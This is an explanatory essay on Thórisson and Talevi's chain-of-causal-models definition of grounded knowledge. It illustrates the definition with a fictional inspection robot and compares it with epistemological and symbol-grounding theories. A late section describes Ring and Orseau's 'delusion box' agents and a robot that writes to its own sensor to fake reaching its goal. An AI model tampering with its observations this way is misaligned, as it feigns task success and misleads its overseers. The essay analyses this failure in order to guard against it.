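# How to judge whether an agent's knowledge of its situation is grounded in reliable causal models

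## Agents, causal models and the definition of grounded knowledge

An agent that acts in the physical world has to connect what it perceives to its goals. To use a sensor reading, it has to know what the reading indicates and what would happen if it acted on that information. One line of research in artificial intelligence calls an agent's knowledge of its situation grounded when an unbroken series of causal models, each reliable enough, connects the agent's perceptions to its goals.

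Take a battery-powered robot that inspects the pipes in a large building. Its voltage sensor gives a low reading. Four pieces of knowledge lead from that reading to the robot's work, and the number after each is its reliability, the share of occasions on which it proves right when the robot applies it:

1. Reading: a low voltage reading means that the charge is low (0.98).
2. Travel: setting off now gets the robot to its dock (0.85).
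3. Charging: docking recharges the battery (0.90).
4. Resumption: a recharged robot goes on inspecting (0.97).

So out of 100 trips that the robot starts on a low battery, 85 end at the dock. The robot and its numbers are fictional, but Talevi (2023), in *Meaning Generation in Autonomous Grounded Systems*, describes a similar agent that must keep its battery above a set level and can take on the intermediate goal of finding a charging station.

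### Agents, situations and goals

The definition of grounded knowledge comes from *A Theory of Foundational Meaning Generation in Autonomous Systems, Natural and Artificial* (Thórisson and Talevi, 2024). Kristinn Thórisson works on general machine intelligence at Reykjavik University and supervised Gregorio Talevi's master's thesis, the one with the charging station.

They define an agent as an embodied system with sensors, actuators and a controller. The controller turns perceptions and goals into actions using limited computing power, time and energy. The robot has a voltage sensor and a camera, its wheels are actuators, and the software that connects them is the controller.

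The world is a set of variables V and functions F that determine the next state of all the variables from their current state, S(t+δ) = F(S(t)). The agent's situation is the part of the world that it can currently measure and affect with relative ease. For the robot, that means its battery and wheels, the corridor it stands in and perhaps the dock at the far end. The boiler room two floors down is part of the world but outside the robot's situation.

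An agent sees very few of the world's variables. Thórisson and Talbot (2018) conclude in *Cumulative Learning With Causal-Relational Models* that, even if every event follows strictly from the one before, an agent that cannot see all the relevant variables will find many of the relations between them partly random, and some of its models will sometimes be wrong. This explains why none of the robot's four numbers is 1.

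Goals form a hierarchy, from those that define what the agent is for down to single actions such as turning a wheel. The robot's top-level goal is to keep inspecting; recharging is a subgoal that it has only because a flat battery would end the inspection. There are also negative goals, which are states to avoid, such as stopping in front of a fire exit. Talevi also requires a chain to end in an explicit goal, one that the controller stores as data and can examine. He contrasts this with the Braitenberg vehicle, a simple machine whose sensors connect directly to its motors, so that it chases or avoids things without representing any such aim. A robot with a low-voltage circuit that merely steered it towards a beacon might reach its dock as often as one with an explicit goal, but it would contain no goal for a chain to end in.

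### Correlation, intervention and common causes

A causal model is a rule for what state follows from a given state or action. Thórisson and Talevi write it as S → S′ with a rule R over the arrow, meaning that applying R to a part of the world in state S results in S′. These rules usually have conditions. For example, docking recharges the battery if the dock has power and the contacts are clean. A model that needs fewer conditions is more general.

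An agent can use one model in both directions. Running the charging model forward, the robot predicts that it will have charge after docking. Running it backward from a goal, the robot finds that it should dock because it wants charge. It can also reason backward from an observation to a likely cause, and this is what happens in the reading link, since the charge causes the reading and never the other way round. That is one reason for a value below 1. A low reading can have other causes, a corroded terminal for instance. (Causal modellers call a variable with two or more separate causes a collider.)

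What makes a model causal is what it implies about intervention, which means setting a variable from outside as opposed to observing its value. Talevi takes his account of this from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl's structural causal model is a triple ⟨U, V, E⟩. U contains background variables that depend on factors outside the model, V contains the variables that the model explains, and E contains one equation for each variable in V:

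vᵢ = eᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of vᵢ. Each equation describes a separate mechanism. Intervening on a variable replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged, so each equation can be read causally only from right to left. Suppose that reading = g(charge) + u, where u is sensor noise. If an engineer connects an external supply to the sensor and forces the reading up to 12 volts, she overrides this equation, but the charge has its own equation and does not change. When the reading has not been forced, she can estimate the charge by solving the reading's equation for it.

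The reading and the charge are at least causally related. Two variables can also move together when neither affects the other, because a common cause affects both. Talevi's example is snowfall and heating. People turn the heating on when it snows, but low temperatures cause both, and turning on the heating doesn't make it snow. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the general principle that any association in the data has a causal explanation. The principle has exceptions, including selection bias, pairs of quantities that both happen to drift over time, and chance.

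The robot could fall into this trap as follows. Its log shows that docking recharges the battery 98 times in 100 when the corridor is dark and 82 times in 100 when the corridor is lit. The corridor is dark on half of the occasions, so the average is the 0.90 of the charging link. Darkness predicts a good charge very well. Should the robot switch off the lights before it docks? Suppose that the staff are the common cause. When they are in, they keep the lights on, and now and then they unplug the dock because they need the socket. Switching off the lights sends nobody home. In Pearl's notation, where do(x) marks a value that someone has set,

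P(recharge | dark) = 0.98

P(recharge | do(dark)) = 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.90

which is what the robot would get by leaving the switch alone. On an evening when the staff are still around, its chance is 0.82 with or without the lights. A robot that only wanted to forecast its next charge could go on using the lights as a sign, and it would do better than one that ignored them.

A longer log of the same kind would not help. In a second building, the lights and the dock might share an overloaded circuit, so that the charger gets too little power whenever the lights are on. The log there could match the first one exactly, yet switching off the lights in that building would raise the rate to 0.98. Someone would have to use the switch to tell the two buildings apart. Thórisson and Talbot quote Pearl's summary of this point, that "'doing' is not reducible to 'seeing'". *Towards Error-Centric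 Intelligence I* (2025), a preprint that proposes building artificial intelligence around the discovery and correction of errors, also starts from the limits of learning from observation.

This is in some tension with how Thórisson's own learners get their models. The learner that Thórisson and Talbot describe notices that A comes before B, records A ⇒ B as a hypothesis, and then tests it through prediction and action. In a footnote, they also count any reliable and repeatable regularity as a causal relation. Read literally, that would admit "dark corridor, good charge" at 0.98, ahead of the real charging link at 0.90. Each of their models stores the ratio of its correct uses to its total uses. This ratio does not show how many successes came from intervening and how many from watching, and for an agent about to act, that difference is most of what matters.

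Causal models form a causal chain when the output state of each model is the input state of the next. Each model is a link in the chain. In Talevi's example, pushing the brake pedal activates the braking mechanism, which slows the car. Without the mechanism, the pedal would not affect the car's speed. The robot's four pieces of knowledge form the same kind of chain, from a voltage reading to continued inspection.

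### The definition

Thórisson and Talevi call an agent's knowledge of a situation grounded when it is possible to form "an unbroken contextualized chain of causal models" from the raw perceptions the situation is now producing to the agent's top-level goals. A chain is broken if the reliability of any model in it is below a minimum threshold. This reliability is explicit metaknowledge, or knowledge about the chain itself, which the agent can reason about just as it reasons about models and goals.

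If rᵢ is the reliability of model mᵢ and θ is the threshold, the knowledge is grounded when a chain m₁, …, mₙ runs from present perceptual data to a top-level goal, with rᵢ ≥ θ for every link. If θ is 0.80, all four of the robot's links pass and its knowledge is grounded. If θ is 0.90, the travel link fails because its reliability is 0.85, and the knowledge is ungrounded, although nothing about the robot or the building has changed. Thórisson and Talevi give no value for θ.

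Some of the definition's wording is loose. It requires only that a chain can be formed, and doesn't specify who forms it or how fast. Talevi's thesis makes a related point more carefully, noting that an agent may have all the connections in its knowledge and still miss them because it searches with limited time and memory. If a robot has five minutes of charge left and needs ten minutes to work out that it should go to the dock, the chain can be formed, but the robot will run out of charge before it can use it. The 2024 paper also doesn't define "contextualized". The thesis defines a context as the agent's environment at a specific moment, with the values that its variables have then. On that reading, each model has to apply under present conditions, so the robot cannot count on the charging link when it can see that the dock has no power.

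The clause about metaknowledge is ambiguous too. If the robot had the same four models but no record of how well they work, an engineer could still compute the four numbers from the building's logs. But the robot could not work out that the trip is the unreliable part and that it should leave earlier next time. It is hard to tell from the text whether this robot fails the definition or meets it without being able to tell that it does. The first reading fits better with the requirement, stated elsewhere in the paper, that the agent be able to reflect on its own knowledge.

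### The present moment, goals and truth

An agent's knowledge is grounded only at a particular time, because the chain starts from data that the agent perceives now. Thórisson and Talevi argue that an agent can measure and change the world only in the present, and that an old measurement still informs it only on the assumption that nothing has changed since. Their "now" lasts from the arrival of a piece of information to the completion of a plan that takes it into account. A voltage reading from this morning therefore can't ground the robot's knowledge this afternoon. An agent can also lose its grounding without forgetting anything. If the voltage sensor fails, all four of the robot's models are as good as they were, but the chain has no current data to start from.

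Grounding is also relative to goals, so an agent can know something accurately without that knowledge being grounded. The robot might have a well-tested model of how humidity changes in the corridor, but if humidity has no bearing on pipe inspection, no chain leads from the model to the top-level goal. The same model can become part of a grounded chain if the robot is also given the job of preventing mould. Talevi illustrates this dependence with an airport announcement that a gate has closed, which is bad news for a traveller who still needs to get through it but hardly matters to one who has just landed and is going home.

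The definition covers an agent's knowledge about a situation as a whole, so read literally, one good chain would ground all of it, including the unused humidity model. This is unlikely to be the intended meaning, since in their wider theory Thórisson and Talevi trace one piece of information at a time to a goal. The definition makes more sense if each piece of knowledge needs its own chain.

The conditions do not require a model to be true. In a footnote, Thórisson and Talevi write that an agent's models of the physical world may always turn out to be incorrect, so nobody can call them true or correct, "only useful and reliable". The robot may model the dock as charging it through metal contacts when the dock actually charges by induction. That model is false but keeps its score of 0.90. Most philosophers would not call it knowledge, however well it works.

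Talevi gives a practical argument for leaving truth out of the definition. An agent has no reason to revise knowledge it treats as beyond doubt, but if it doubts everything, it never acts. It can instead use provisional models, each with a record of how well it has worked so far. The drawback is that grounded knowledge does not guarantee success on any particular occasion. With θ at 0.80, the robot's knowledge is grounded every time it sets off for the dock, including the 15 times in 100 when it does not arrive.

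### What the authors wanted it for

Thórisson and Talevi set out to develop a theory of meaning, and grounding is one component of it. Following the philosopher David Lewis, they separate semantic meaning, which concerns what words and symbols stand for, from foundational meaning, which concerns why anything should matter to anyone. Their example is a parrot that squawks a threat. The listener understands the words but is not frightened, because nothing she knows about parrots suggests that the squawk will lead to harm.

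For an agent A that receives information I in situation σ with relevant knowledge K, they write the foundational meaning as

M(I) = Pr(I, σ, K) → G′ → Pl

The agent derives predictions Pr from the information, new or updated goals G′ from the predictions, and plans Pl from the goals. The meaning of a low voltage reading for the robot consists of the prediction that the robot will soon stop, the new goal of reaching the dock, and a route there. Reliable causal models must link these elements all the way up to a top-level goal. According to the same discussion, the grounding is stronger the more reliable the weakest link is. This makes grounding a matter of degree, whereas the definition has a cut-off.

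They tie all this closely to autonomy, by which they mean an agent's ability to act on its own knowledge without help from a designer or teacher. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments, but they point to a rudimentary implementation in AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), a system that learns causal models and reasons with them.

### What the definition leaves to its users

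Anyone applying the definition to an actual agent first has to decide whether it is the right standard. Someone who cares whether the robot's beliefs are true, or whether it will reach the dock tonight, may want a different one. Anyone who uses this definition also has to choose θ.

Whether a chain passes a fixed threshold also depends on how it is divided into links. Suppose the robot replaces its travel model with two models, one for reaching the lift and one for getting from the lift to the dock, each with a reliability of 0.92. If they fail independently, the whole trip still succeeds about 85 times in 100. But with θ at 0.90, the single travel link breaks the chain and the two shorter links do not. This matters in practice because the learner that Thórisson and Talbot describe may merge a series of models into one to save computation, and under a fixed threshold such a change could break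 a chain or restore it.

Thórisson and Talevi give no formula for calculating the reliability of each link. They tie reliability to how effective, efficient and useful a model is for predicting, affecting, explaining and re-creating things, and a plain success rate like the robot's covers only part of that. A threshold on single links also doesn't limit how many links a chain can have, so a chain of forty links at 0.85 passes as easily as one link at 0.85. Talevi considered defining a reliability for whole chains, but judged this harder than it looks and left it for later work.

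Finally, somebody has to check the numbers. The 0.85 for travel is the robot's own entry about itself. If the robot logs a trip only when it reaches the dock, trips that end early with a dead battery will be missing from the log, and the entry will be 1.

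## Choosing a standard for grounded knowledge

Philosophers and researchers on meaning proposed other standards long before Thórisson and Talevi wrote theirs. Some concern what must connect a belief to a fact for the belief to count as knowledge, and others concern what makes a symbol inside a machine stand for something. Applying these standards often leads to a different conclusion than applying the chain definition to the same agent in the same situation.

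Much of the philosophical work responds to a 1963 paper by Edmund Gettier. The usual view had been that knowledge is justified true belief. Gettier described people who have good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck, which few philosophers would call knowledge. Several tried to rule out the luck by also requiring some connection between the belief and the fact.

### Causes and reliable processes

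Alvin Goldman proposed in 1967 that a person knows a fact when the fact is causally connected in an appropriate way to the person's belief in it. Perception and memory are appropriate connections, and so is inference if the person correctly reconstructs the important steps of the causal chain. In one of his examples, a man sees solidified lava around a mountain and concludes that the mountain erupted centuries ago. If the eruption put the lava there, he knows that it happened. But suppose someone removed all the lava, and a century later someone else scattered new lava in the same places. The man's conclusion is still true, but he doesn't know that the mountain erupted, because the eruption isn't causally connected to his belief.

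The fact and the belief may also have a common cause, which is how Goldman allows for knowledge of the future. If a friend tells you on Sunday that she means to go into town on Monday, her intention causes both your belief and her trip. The robot needs this provision because its arrival at the dock is still in the future when it sets off.

For inferred knowledge, Goldman requires a causal chain in the world and a matching chain in the person's reasoning. The chain definition keeps the reasoning chain and extends it to a goal.

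Goldman's 1979 theory, process reliabilism, no longer requires a causal connection between a belief and the fact. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. A process that takes other beliefs as input needs only conditional reliability, meaning that its outputs are mostly true when its inputs are true. The robot's 0.90 for charging is a similar figure, since it measures how often a recharge follows once the robot has docked. Goldman didn't require perfect reliability and, like Thórisson and Talevi, gave no minimum. Because this is a theory of justification, knowledge also requires at least that the belief be true. The believer doesn't have to know how reliable the process is, so a robot with no record of its own success rates could have justified beliefs.

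The best-known difficulty for this theory is the generality problem. When the robot reads a hall clock at dusk through a dirty lens, the process can be described as using its camera, reading a clock, or reading a clock at dusk through a dirty lens. Each of these has its own success rate, and philosophers have not agreed on how to choose the one that counts. Anyone who measures a link's reliability faces the same choice. The robot's figure of 0.85 for travel is an average over quiet evenings and busy mornings, and the figure for busy mornings alone could be much lower.

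### Information that survives copying

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises a theory that he had published as a book in 1981. Knowledge, for him, is belief that information causes. A signal r carries the information that a source s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the source. A car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if, given the reading, some petrol is certain to be there. The belief must also arise from the feature of the signal that carries the information. Suppose a friend has agreed to give three quick knocks, pause, and give three more. If you would have taken any knock for hers, you don't know that she has arrived, even when she knocks as agreed.

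His most interesting reason for insisting on certainty is what he calls the xerox principle. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A probability threshold below 1 violates this principle. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a message goes through ten copies, each faithful with probability 0.95. Every copy passes the threshold relative to the one before it. But if the copies fail independently, the chance that all ten are faithful is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which is well below the threshold. With probability 1 at each step, the information would arrive after any number of copies.

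Dretske gives two more reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with a probability of 0.91, but might not carry the information that s is both, because the joint probability may be below 0.9. He also thinks any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary. If you draw a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

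The copying argument counts directly against the chain definition, under which all ten links would pass at a θ of 0.90. A defender can rightly answer that an agent has to act without certainty, but that doesn't justify ignoring how the losses accumulate across the links.

The obvious objection to Dretske's standard is that almost nothing would count as knowledge. Dretske raises it himself, and the philosopher of science Patrick Suppes presses it in *Probability and information*, a commentary published alongside the précis. Real particle counters miss some particles and register others that aren't there, yet it would be absurd to call an experiment that uses them uninformative. In one of Dretske's examples, an attendant learns a boiler's pressure from its gauge. Suppes thinks the attendant could know at most what the gauge reads. The copying argument doesn't trouble him, because people expect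 information to decay as it passes from one source to another and allow for it.

Dretske replies that engineers always treat some conditions as fixed when they describe an instrument. They assume that its spring won't weaken, its wires will keep the same resistance, and no prankster will interfere. He calls these channel conditions and sets the probability of their changing to 0. If every logical possibility counted as a real one, no signal would carry any information, just as no pocket would be empty if dust and air molecules counted as things. Even unlikely possibilities still matter if they fall outside the channel conditions. You can't know that Jimmy is home from seeing him come through the door if it might have been his twin brother Johnny, even though Johnny is rarely home this early.

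This reply can give either verdict on the robot. Suppose that 2 in 100 low readings are wrong, all because of corroded terminals. If clean terminals are a channel condition, a low reading makes a low charge certain, and the robot knows that its charge is low. If corrosion is a live possibility in this damp building, the robot never knows from the reading that its charge is low, even in the 98 cases where the reading is right. Dretske admits that the choice of conditions is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. This is awkward for his account because he objected to thresholds below 1 as arbitrary.

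The reply also works better for errors with known causes. An engineer can assume a sound spring, but Suppes stresses errors whose causes nobody can identify and which persist however careful the measurement is. There is no obvious condition to hold fixed that would remove them. Dretske can allow some tolerance, so that a noisy sensor carries the information that the charge is "below a fifth" even when it can't carry an exact value. But this gives certainty only if the noise never exceeds the tolerance.

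### Tracking the truth

Robert Nozick's account, also from 1981, is about what a person would believe if things were different. Someone knows that p when four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. The person believes p.
3. If p were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If p were true in slightly different circumstances, the person would still believe it.

The last two conditions hold fixed the person's method of forming the belief. In Nozick's example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would believe he was well either way. She still knows he is well, because her method is looking at him, and if he were visibly ill in front of her, she would notice.

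If the robot's battery were full and everything else were as close as possible to the way it is, a robot with a sound sensor would not believe that the charge was low, so condition 3 holds. The conditions involve no probability or threshold. They concern this occasion and the possibilities close to it, whereas a link's reliability is a rate over many occasions. Two robots with the same rate of 0.98 can therefore differ in whether they meet the conditions on a given evening, if one of them has a terminal about to fail.

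### What makes a symbol stand for something

People in artificial intelligence more often use "grounding" for the separate problem of how an agent's internal states come to be about anything. Some state inside the robot has to be about its charge before anyone can ask whether the robot knows that its charge is low.

Frank Ramsey suggested an answer in 1927, using the example of a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. The chicken's avoidance amounts to a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, because avoiding them is useful only if they are. Jamie Whyte developed this idea in 1990 under the name success semantics. On this view, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. A flag in the robot's memory means "the charge is low" if the actions it leads to succeed when the charge is low. But a trip to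 the dock can fail because the lift is stuck, even though the flag was right. Either the flag's meaning includes a working lift, which is implausible, or the account needs some way to exclude such obstacles.

In his 1990 paper on the symbol grounding problem, Stevan Harnad starts with a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every symbol leads only to other symbols. He proposes connecting a set of elementary symbols to the senses. The system keeps copies of sensory patterns, learns which features separate one category from another, and attaches names to the categories. It can then combine these names to form new symbols, just as someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a striped horse". The chain definition also starts from the senses, but Harnad requires no goal or minimum success rate. The robot could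 therefore have a well-grounded symbol for docks and still be wrong about where its own dock is.

In Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a program designed to reason with insufficient knowledge and resources, a statement's truth value measures how far the system's experience supports it. A term's meaning is its relations to other terms in that experience. Wang calls this experience-grounded semantics. Two robots with different histories can both correctly give the same statement different truth values. Wang's view is close to that of Thórisson and Talevi, who hold that an agent can call its models useful and reliable but never true. Neither view depends on comparing the agent's beliefs with the world from outside.

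### Flint's search for a physical definition

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of essays on the online forum LessWrong, Flint (2021) tried to describe knowledge without referring to agents or beliefs. He asked how anyone could test a claim that knowledge is building up in a particular region of a closed physical system. Engineers produce machine-learning systems by large-scale search and have little understanding of how they work inside. A system that was deceiving its trainers would not answer honestly about what it had learned, so Flint wanted a way to find its knowledge without asking it.

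The opening essay, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, lists four attempts to define knowledge and a counterexample to each. In the simplest, a region gains knowledge as it comes to resemble its surroundings, as a paper map does. But a map in computer memory looks nothing like the coastline it represents. So Flint tries mutual information, a measure of how much one can infer about the state of one thing from the state of another. By that definition, even a rock in orbit would know a great deal about human affairs, because light reflected from the Earth leaves tiny traces on the rock's surface. He can exclude the rock by counting only information in a digital form, such as the bits in a computer. But then a machine that only records everything it sees would count as knowing more than a person who forgets the observations but builds usable models from them.

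This last counterexample supports one part of the chain definition. The robot's raw log holds more information about the building than its four causal models do, but the robot can act on the models straight away. In the comments, Flint says he is looking for something like readiness for action. When a reader suggests that this might come down to simplicity, he replies that marks carved in wood can record the moon's path over many nights very simply but don't give anyone the power that a textbook on Newtonian mechanics does.

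His fourth attempt defines knowledge through action. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, he imagines moving an agent into a different environment without warning and comparing its performance with how it would have done had it been there from the start. One go-kart uses a camera to plan a right turn. If someone swaps in a left turn at the last moment, it does worse than if it had approached the left turn normally. Another go-kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects its course, so the swap doesn't affect its performance, even if the go-kart records everything its sensors detect. By this test, only the planning go-kart has gained knowledge of the track.

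An odd consequence is that as an agent gains knowledge, its success depends more on the world being a certain way. The same essay describes a computer with only enough power to send one message to a satellite. At the start, the computer has a fair chance of reaching the satellite wherever it is. As the computer narrows down the satellite's position, it becomes more certain to fail if the satellite is somewhere else.

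The counterexample is a ship that sinks after its crew has drawn an accurate map of a coastline but before anyone has used the map. No action ever depended on the map, so by this definition the crew gained no knowledge, which Flint finds hard to accept. A reader answered that the knowledge went down with the ship, but Flint pointed out that this assumes there was knowledge to lose. He would also want to know if his robot vacuum cleaner was building a model of human psychology, even if it had not yet acted on that model.

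### Four test cases

In all of the following cases the robot's belief is true.

- **Stopped clock.** The dock has power only from six in the evening. At exactly six, the robot reads six o'clock on a hall clock that stopped at six this morning.
- **Dock among copies.** In the well-known original, a driver sees a real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts. Here, nine cardboard copies of the dock stand in the corridor, and the robot happens to look at the real one.
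- **Replayed recording.** Someone has connected the robot's camera input to yesterday's recording. It shows an empty corridor, and the corridor is empty today as well.
- **Unused belief.** The robot has an accurate belief about the humidity in the corridor, which has no bearing on any of its goals.

| Standard | Stopped clock | Dock among copies | Replayed recording | Unused belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
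| Chain definition | grounded | grounded | depends on the reading | not grounded |
| Goldman's causal theory | not known | known | not known | known |
| Process reliabilism | justified, if the process is "reading clocks" | justified, if the process is "recognising docks" | justified, if the process is "looking" | justified |
| Dretske | not known | not known | not known | known |
| Nozick | not known | not known | not known | known |
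| Success semantics | true | true | true | true |
| Harnad | has meaning | has meaning | has meaning | has meaning |
| Wang | supported | supported | supported | supported |
| Flint's action test | no knowledge | knowledge of something dock-shaped | no knowledge | no knowledge |

Success semantics, Harnad's account and Wang's account each treat all the cases alike, because none of them is meant to separate knowledge from a lucky guess. They can't replace the chain definition, although an agent's symbols must mean something for it to have a chain.

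**The clock.** The robot sees the clock face now, its model of clocks has an excellent record, and the time matters for recharging, so every link in the chain passes. But the clock has stopped, so the time didn't cause the position of the hands, and the clock would show six at any hour. A minute later, the robot would still believe it was six. The robot therefore doesn't know the time according to the causal theory, Dretske or Nozick. One could defend the chain definition by making "the clock is running" a condition of the clock model, so that the model doesn't apply here. This gives the more natural verdict, but then the robot can't tell from its own knowledge whether it has a chain.

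Goldman's causal theory agrees with the chain definition about the cardboard copies, since the real dock caused the robot's belief. Most people have the opposite intuition about the barn, and that case became a standard objection to the causal theory. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), Goldman still explained knowledge by the causal processes that produce or sustain belief, but he now required the perceiver to be able to tell the object from relevant alternatives. The robot can't tell a real dock from a cardboard copy. If it is equally likely to look at any of the ten, the chance that it is looking at a real dock is 0.1. Under Flint's test, the robot would do worse if someone moved it to a bare wall, but not if they moved it to a cardboard copy, so it has learned only that something dock-shaped is there.

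Saul Kripke found a problem for Nozick in a variant of this case. Suppose the real dock is red and nobody could have made a red copy. If there were no red dock in front of the robot, it wouldn't believe there was one, so by Nozick's standard it knows that it is facing a red dock. But it doesn't know that it is facing a dock, because a grey copy would have fooled it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle*, Nozick accepts that someone can know "p and q" without knowing q. This is a serious drawback for an agent that reasons in chains. The charging model takes "there is a dock ahead" as its input, and the robot couldn't count on knowing that even when it knew something stronger.

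**The recording.** If a crate stood in the corridor today, yesterday's recording would still show an empty floor. So the robot doesn't know that the corridor is empty, according to the causal theory and to Dretske's and Nozick's accounts. It may still know other things from the same images, such as where the dock is. If nobody ever moves the dock, yesterday's images are good evidence of its location today, and they would have shown it somewhere else if it had been somewhere else.

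In the chain definition, Thórisson and Talevi require perceptual data "generated in the 'now'" from the agent's situation. Whether the recording qualifies depends on how strictly we read that phrase. Its images come from yesterday's corridor, so a strict reading rules it out. On a looser reading it qualifies, because the player is part of the robot's surroundings and is sending new data to the controller now. The strict reading fits Thórisson and Talevi's intention better, but it makes grounding depend on a fact about the camera cable that is not in the robot's models.

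The unused belief fails only the chain definition and Flint's action test. Flint took this as a reason to give up his test. Thórisson and Talevi would presumably accept the result, since their theory is about why information matters to an agent. Success semantics is more permissive because a belief gets its content from every desire it could combine with, including desires the agent doesn't currently have. If the chain definition were relaxed in the same way, to accept a chain to any goal the agent might someday have, the requirement would exclude almost nothing, because nearly every accurate model could serve some possible goal.

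### Chains in the agent and connections in the world

Two robots could have identical models, records of past success and incoming images, even though one is viewing a corridor through a live camera and the other is receiving yesterday's recording of it. A standard based only on what is inside the robots has to treat them alike. The causal theory and Dretske's and Nozick's accounts distinguish between them, because only the first robot's belief depends on the corridor as it is today.

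The chain definition and its philosophical rivals disagree mainly about whether the conditions for knowledge concern the agent or the world. Apart from the clause about present data, the chain definition's conditions concern the models an agent has and the numbers it stores, whereas Dretske's concern the world, so much so that a person can know something without being reliable in general. His example is a gullible man who would believe you if you told him there were three elephants in your backyard. When he sees the elephants for himself, he knows that they are there.

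Conditions inside the agent are more practical because the agent can check them. When the robot decides whether to set off, it can look up the reliability of each link and compare it with θ. It can't look up whether its belief about the corridor would change if the corridor did. It could use another sensor, but then it would need to trust that sensor too. An engineer standing in the corridor could check directly. So the chain definition suits an agent that has to act on the information it has, while a person deciding whether to trust the agent also needs to know how its beliefs depend on the world.

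The two kinds of standard would be closer if "reliability" meant the success rate under present conditions rather than the rate in the robot's records. Suppose the robot's recorded success rate for recognising docks is 0.97, but its real rate in the corridor with the cardboard copies is 0.10. With θ at 0.80, the link passes on the recorded rate and fails on the present one. The stopped clock would also fail, since it is right only twice a day. Thórisson and Talevi's remarks on reliability support both readings.

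Even an accurate present rate would not reveal that the robot is watching a recording. If the corridor is empty on 97 days out of 100, a robot that watches old recordings and concludes "the corridor is empty" will be right 97 times in 100. The images contribute nothing to that accuracy. To discover this, someone has to intervene, for example by putting a crate in the corridor and checking whether the images change.

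A sensible working standard would therefore keep the chain of models and add a requirement like Nozick's condition 3 to its first link, so that present perception has to change when the relevant part of the situation changes. This rules out the replayed recording and the stopped clock. It would rule out the real dock among copies only if the test included swapping the dock for a copy, so anyone applying the standard still has to decide which alternatives are relevant, as Dretske does.

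### When the goal is about perception

Unlike nearly all of its rivals, the chain definition requires a link to a goal, and this requirement has its own weakness. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described this weakness in 2011 with a thought experiment about ideal agents that have unlimited computing power. Each agent has a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to change its observations in any way.

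Ring and Orseau considered agents with four aims. One maximises reward received through its senses, one tries to reach a goal defined by its observations, one tries to predict its observations, and one tries to gain knowledge of its environment. They argued, without giving full proofs, that all but the knowledge-seeking agent would use a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own observations, to get what they wanted. The knowledge-seeking agent learns little about its environment from observations it has made up.

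The robot would have the same problem if its designers had written its top-level goal as "the voltage sensor reads at least 12 volts". Suppose it can write to the sensor's memory, and doing so produces the desired reading 999 times in 1,000. It then has a one-link chain from what it perceives to its top-level goal, with a reliability of 0.999. The weakest link in its chain to the dock has a reliability of only 0.85, so by Thórisson and Talevi's weakest-link measure, the knowledge behind the false reading is better grounded. The robot can also test this model by intervening as often as it likes, so the model is more than a correlation. Goldman, Dretske and Nozick could all agree that the robot knows what will happen when it changes the reading, but if it acts on that knowledge, it stays where it is and runs out of charge.

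One reply is to define goals in terms of the world. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should calculate the value of an outcome from its model of the environment and not directly from its observations. The robot would then evaluate each plan by its predicted effect on the charge. Its model implies that changing the reading doesn't change the charge, so a plan to change the reading has no value. Thórisson and Talevi's formal definitions already treat goals as states of the world.

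This works only if the robot's model separates the reading from the charge and the robot uses that model before it acts. A robot that has learned to treat the two as one variable will see nothing wrong with the plan. And if a robot has already changed the reading, it may later estimate its charge from the false reading and conclude that it no longer needs the dock.

Designers could also block the robot's access to the sensor's memory. This is easy and worth doing, but it stops only the ways of manipulating the reading that they anticipated. The robot might find, for example, that parking next to a certain machine raises the reading. An agent that is good at discovering causal models will tend to find more of these methods over time, so the protection weakens as the agent improves. Giving the robot the aim of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent would avoid the problem, but such a robot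 would have no reason to keep inspecting pipes it already understood.

A defender of the chain definition can also say that the robot's knowledge is fine and its goal is wrong. That seems right, since the definition isn't meant to show that a goal is good. But then an unbroken chain is no evidence that the robot will do its job, and anyone who relies on one should check which variables appear in the top-level goal. If they are all sensor readings, the most reliable chain may never take the robot to the dock.

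## Building the chain from perception to goals

An agent with a sound top-level goal still has to find the models that lead from what it perceives now to that goal. The robot's memory could hold thousands of models about lifts, doors, damp and wet floors, and only four of them lead from the low voltage reading back to inspection.

### Searching from both ends

A causal model has a left side that describes a cause and a right side that describes its effect. In forward chaining, the agent perceives or predicts something that matches the left side, and so predicts the right side. In backward chaining, one of the agent's goals matches the right side, and the agent adopts the left side as a subgoal. That subgoal may match the right side of another model, and the process continues until the agent reaches a command it can execute.

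| Model | Left side (cause) | Right side (effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | the charge is low | the voltage reading is low |
| Travel | the robot sets off for the dock on a low charge | the robot is docked |
| Charging | the robot is docked | the battery is charged |
| Resumption | the battery is charged | the robot is inspecting |

Starting from its top-level goal, the robot works backward:

1. It wants to be inspecting. The resumption model has that on its right side, so a charged battery becomes a subgoal.
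2. The charging model turns this into the subgoal of being docked.
3. The travel model turns that into setting off for the dock, which the robot can do by sending a command to its wheels.

The travel model also includes a low charge, which the robot has to detect with its sensors. So the robot starts a second search from the voltage reading. The reading matches the right side of the reading model, so the robot infers that a low charge is the likely cause. The two searches now meet at the left side of the travel model, which completes the chain.

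Talevi formally defines a causal chain as a series of links in which each link's right-hand term is the next link's left-hand term. The travel, charging and resumption links fit this definition, but the reading link does not, because the charge causes the reading.

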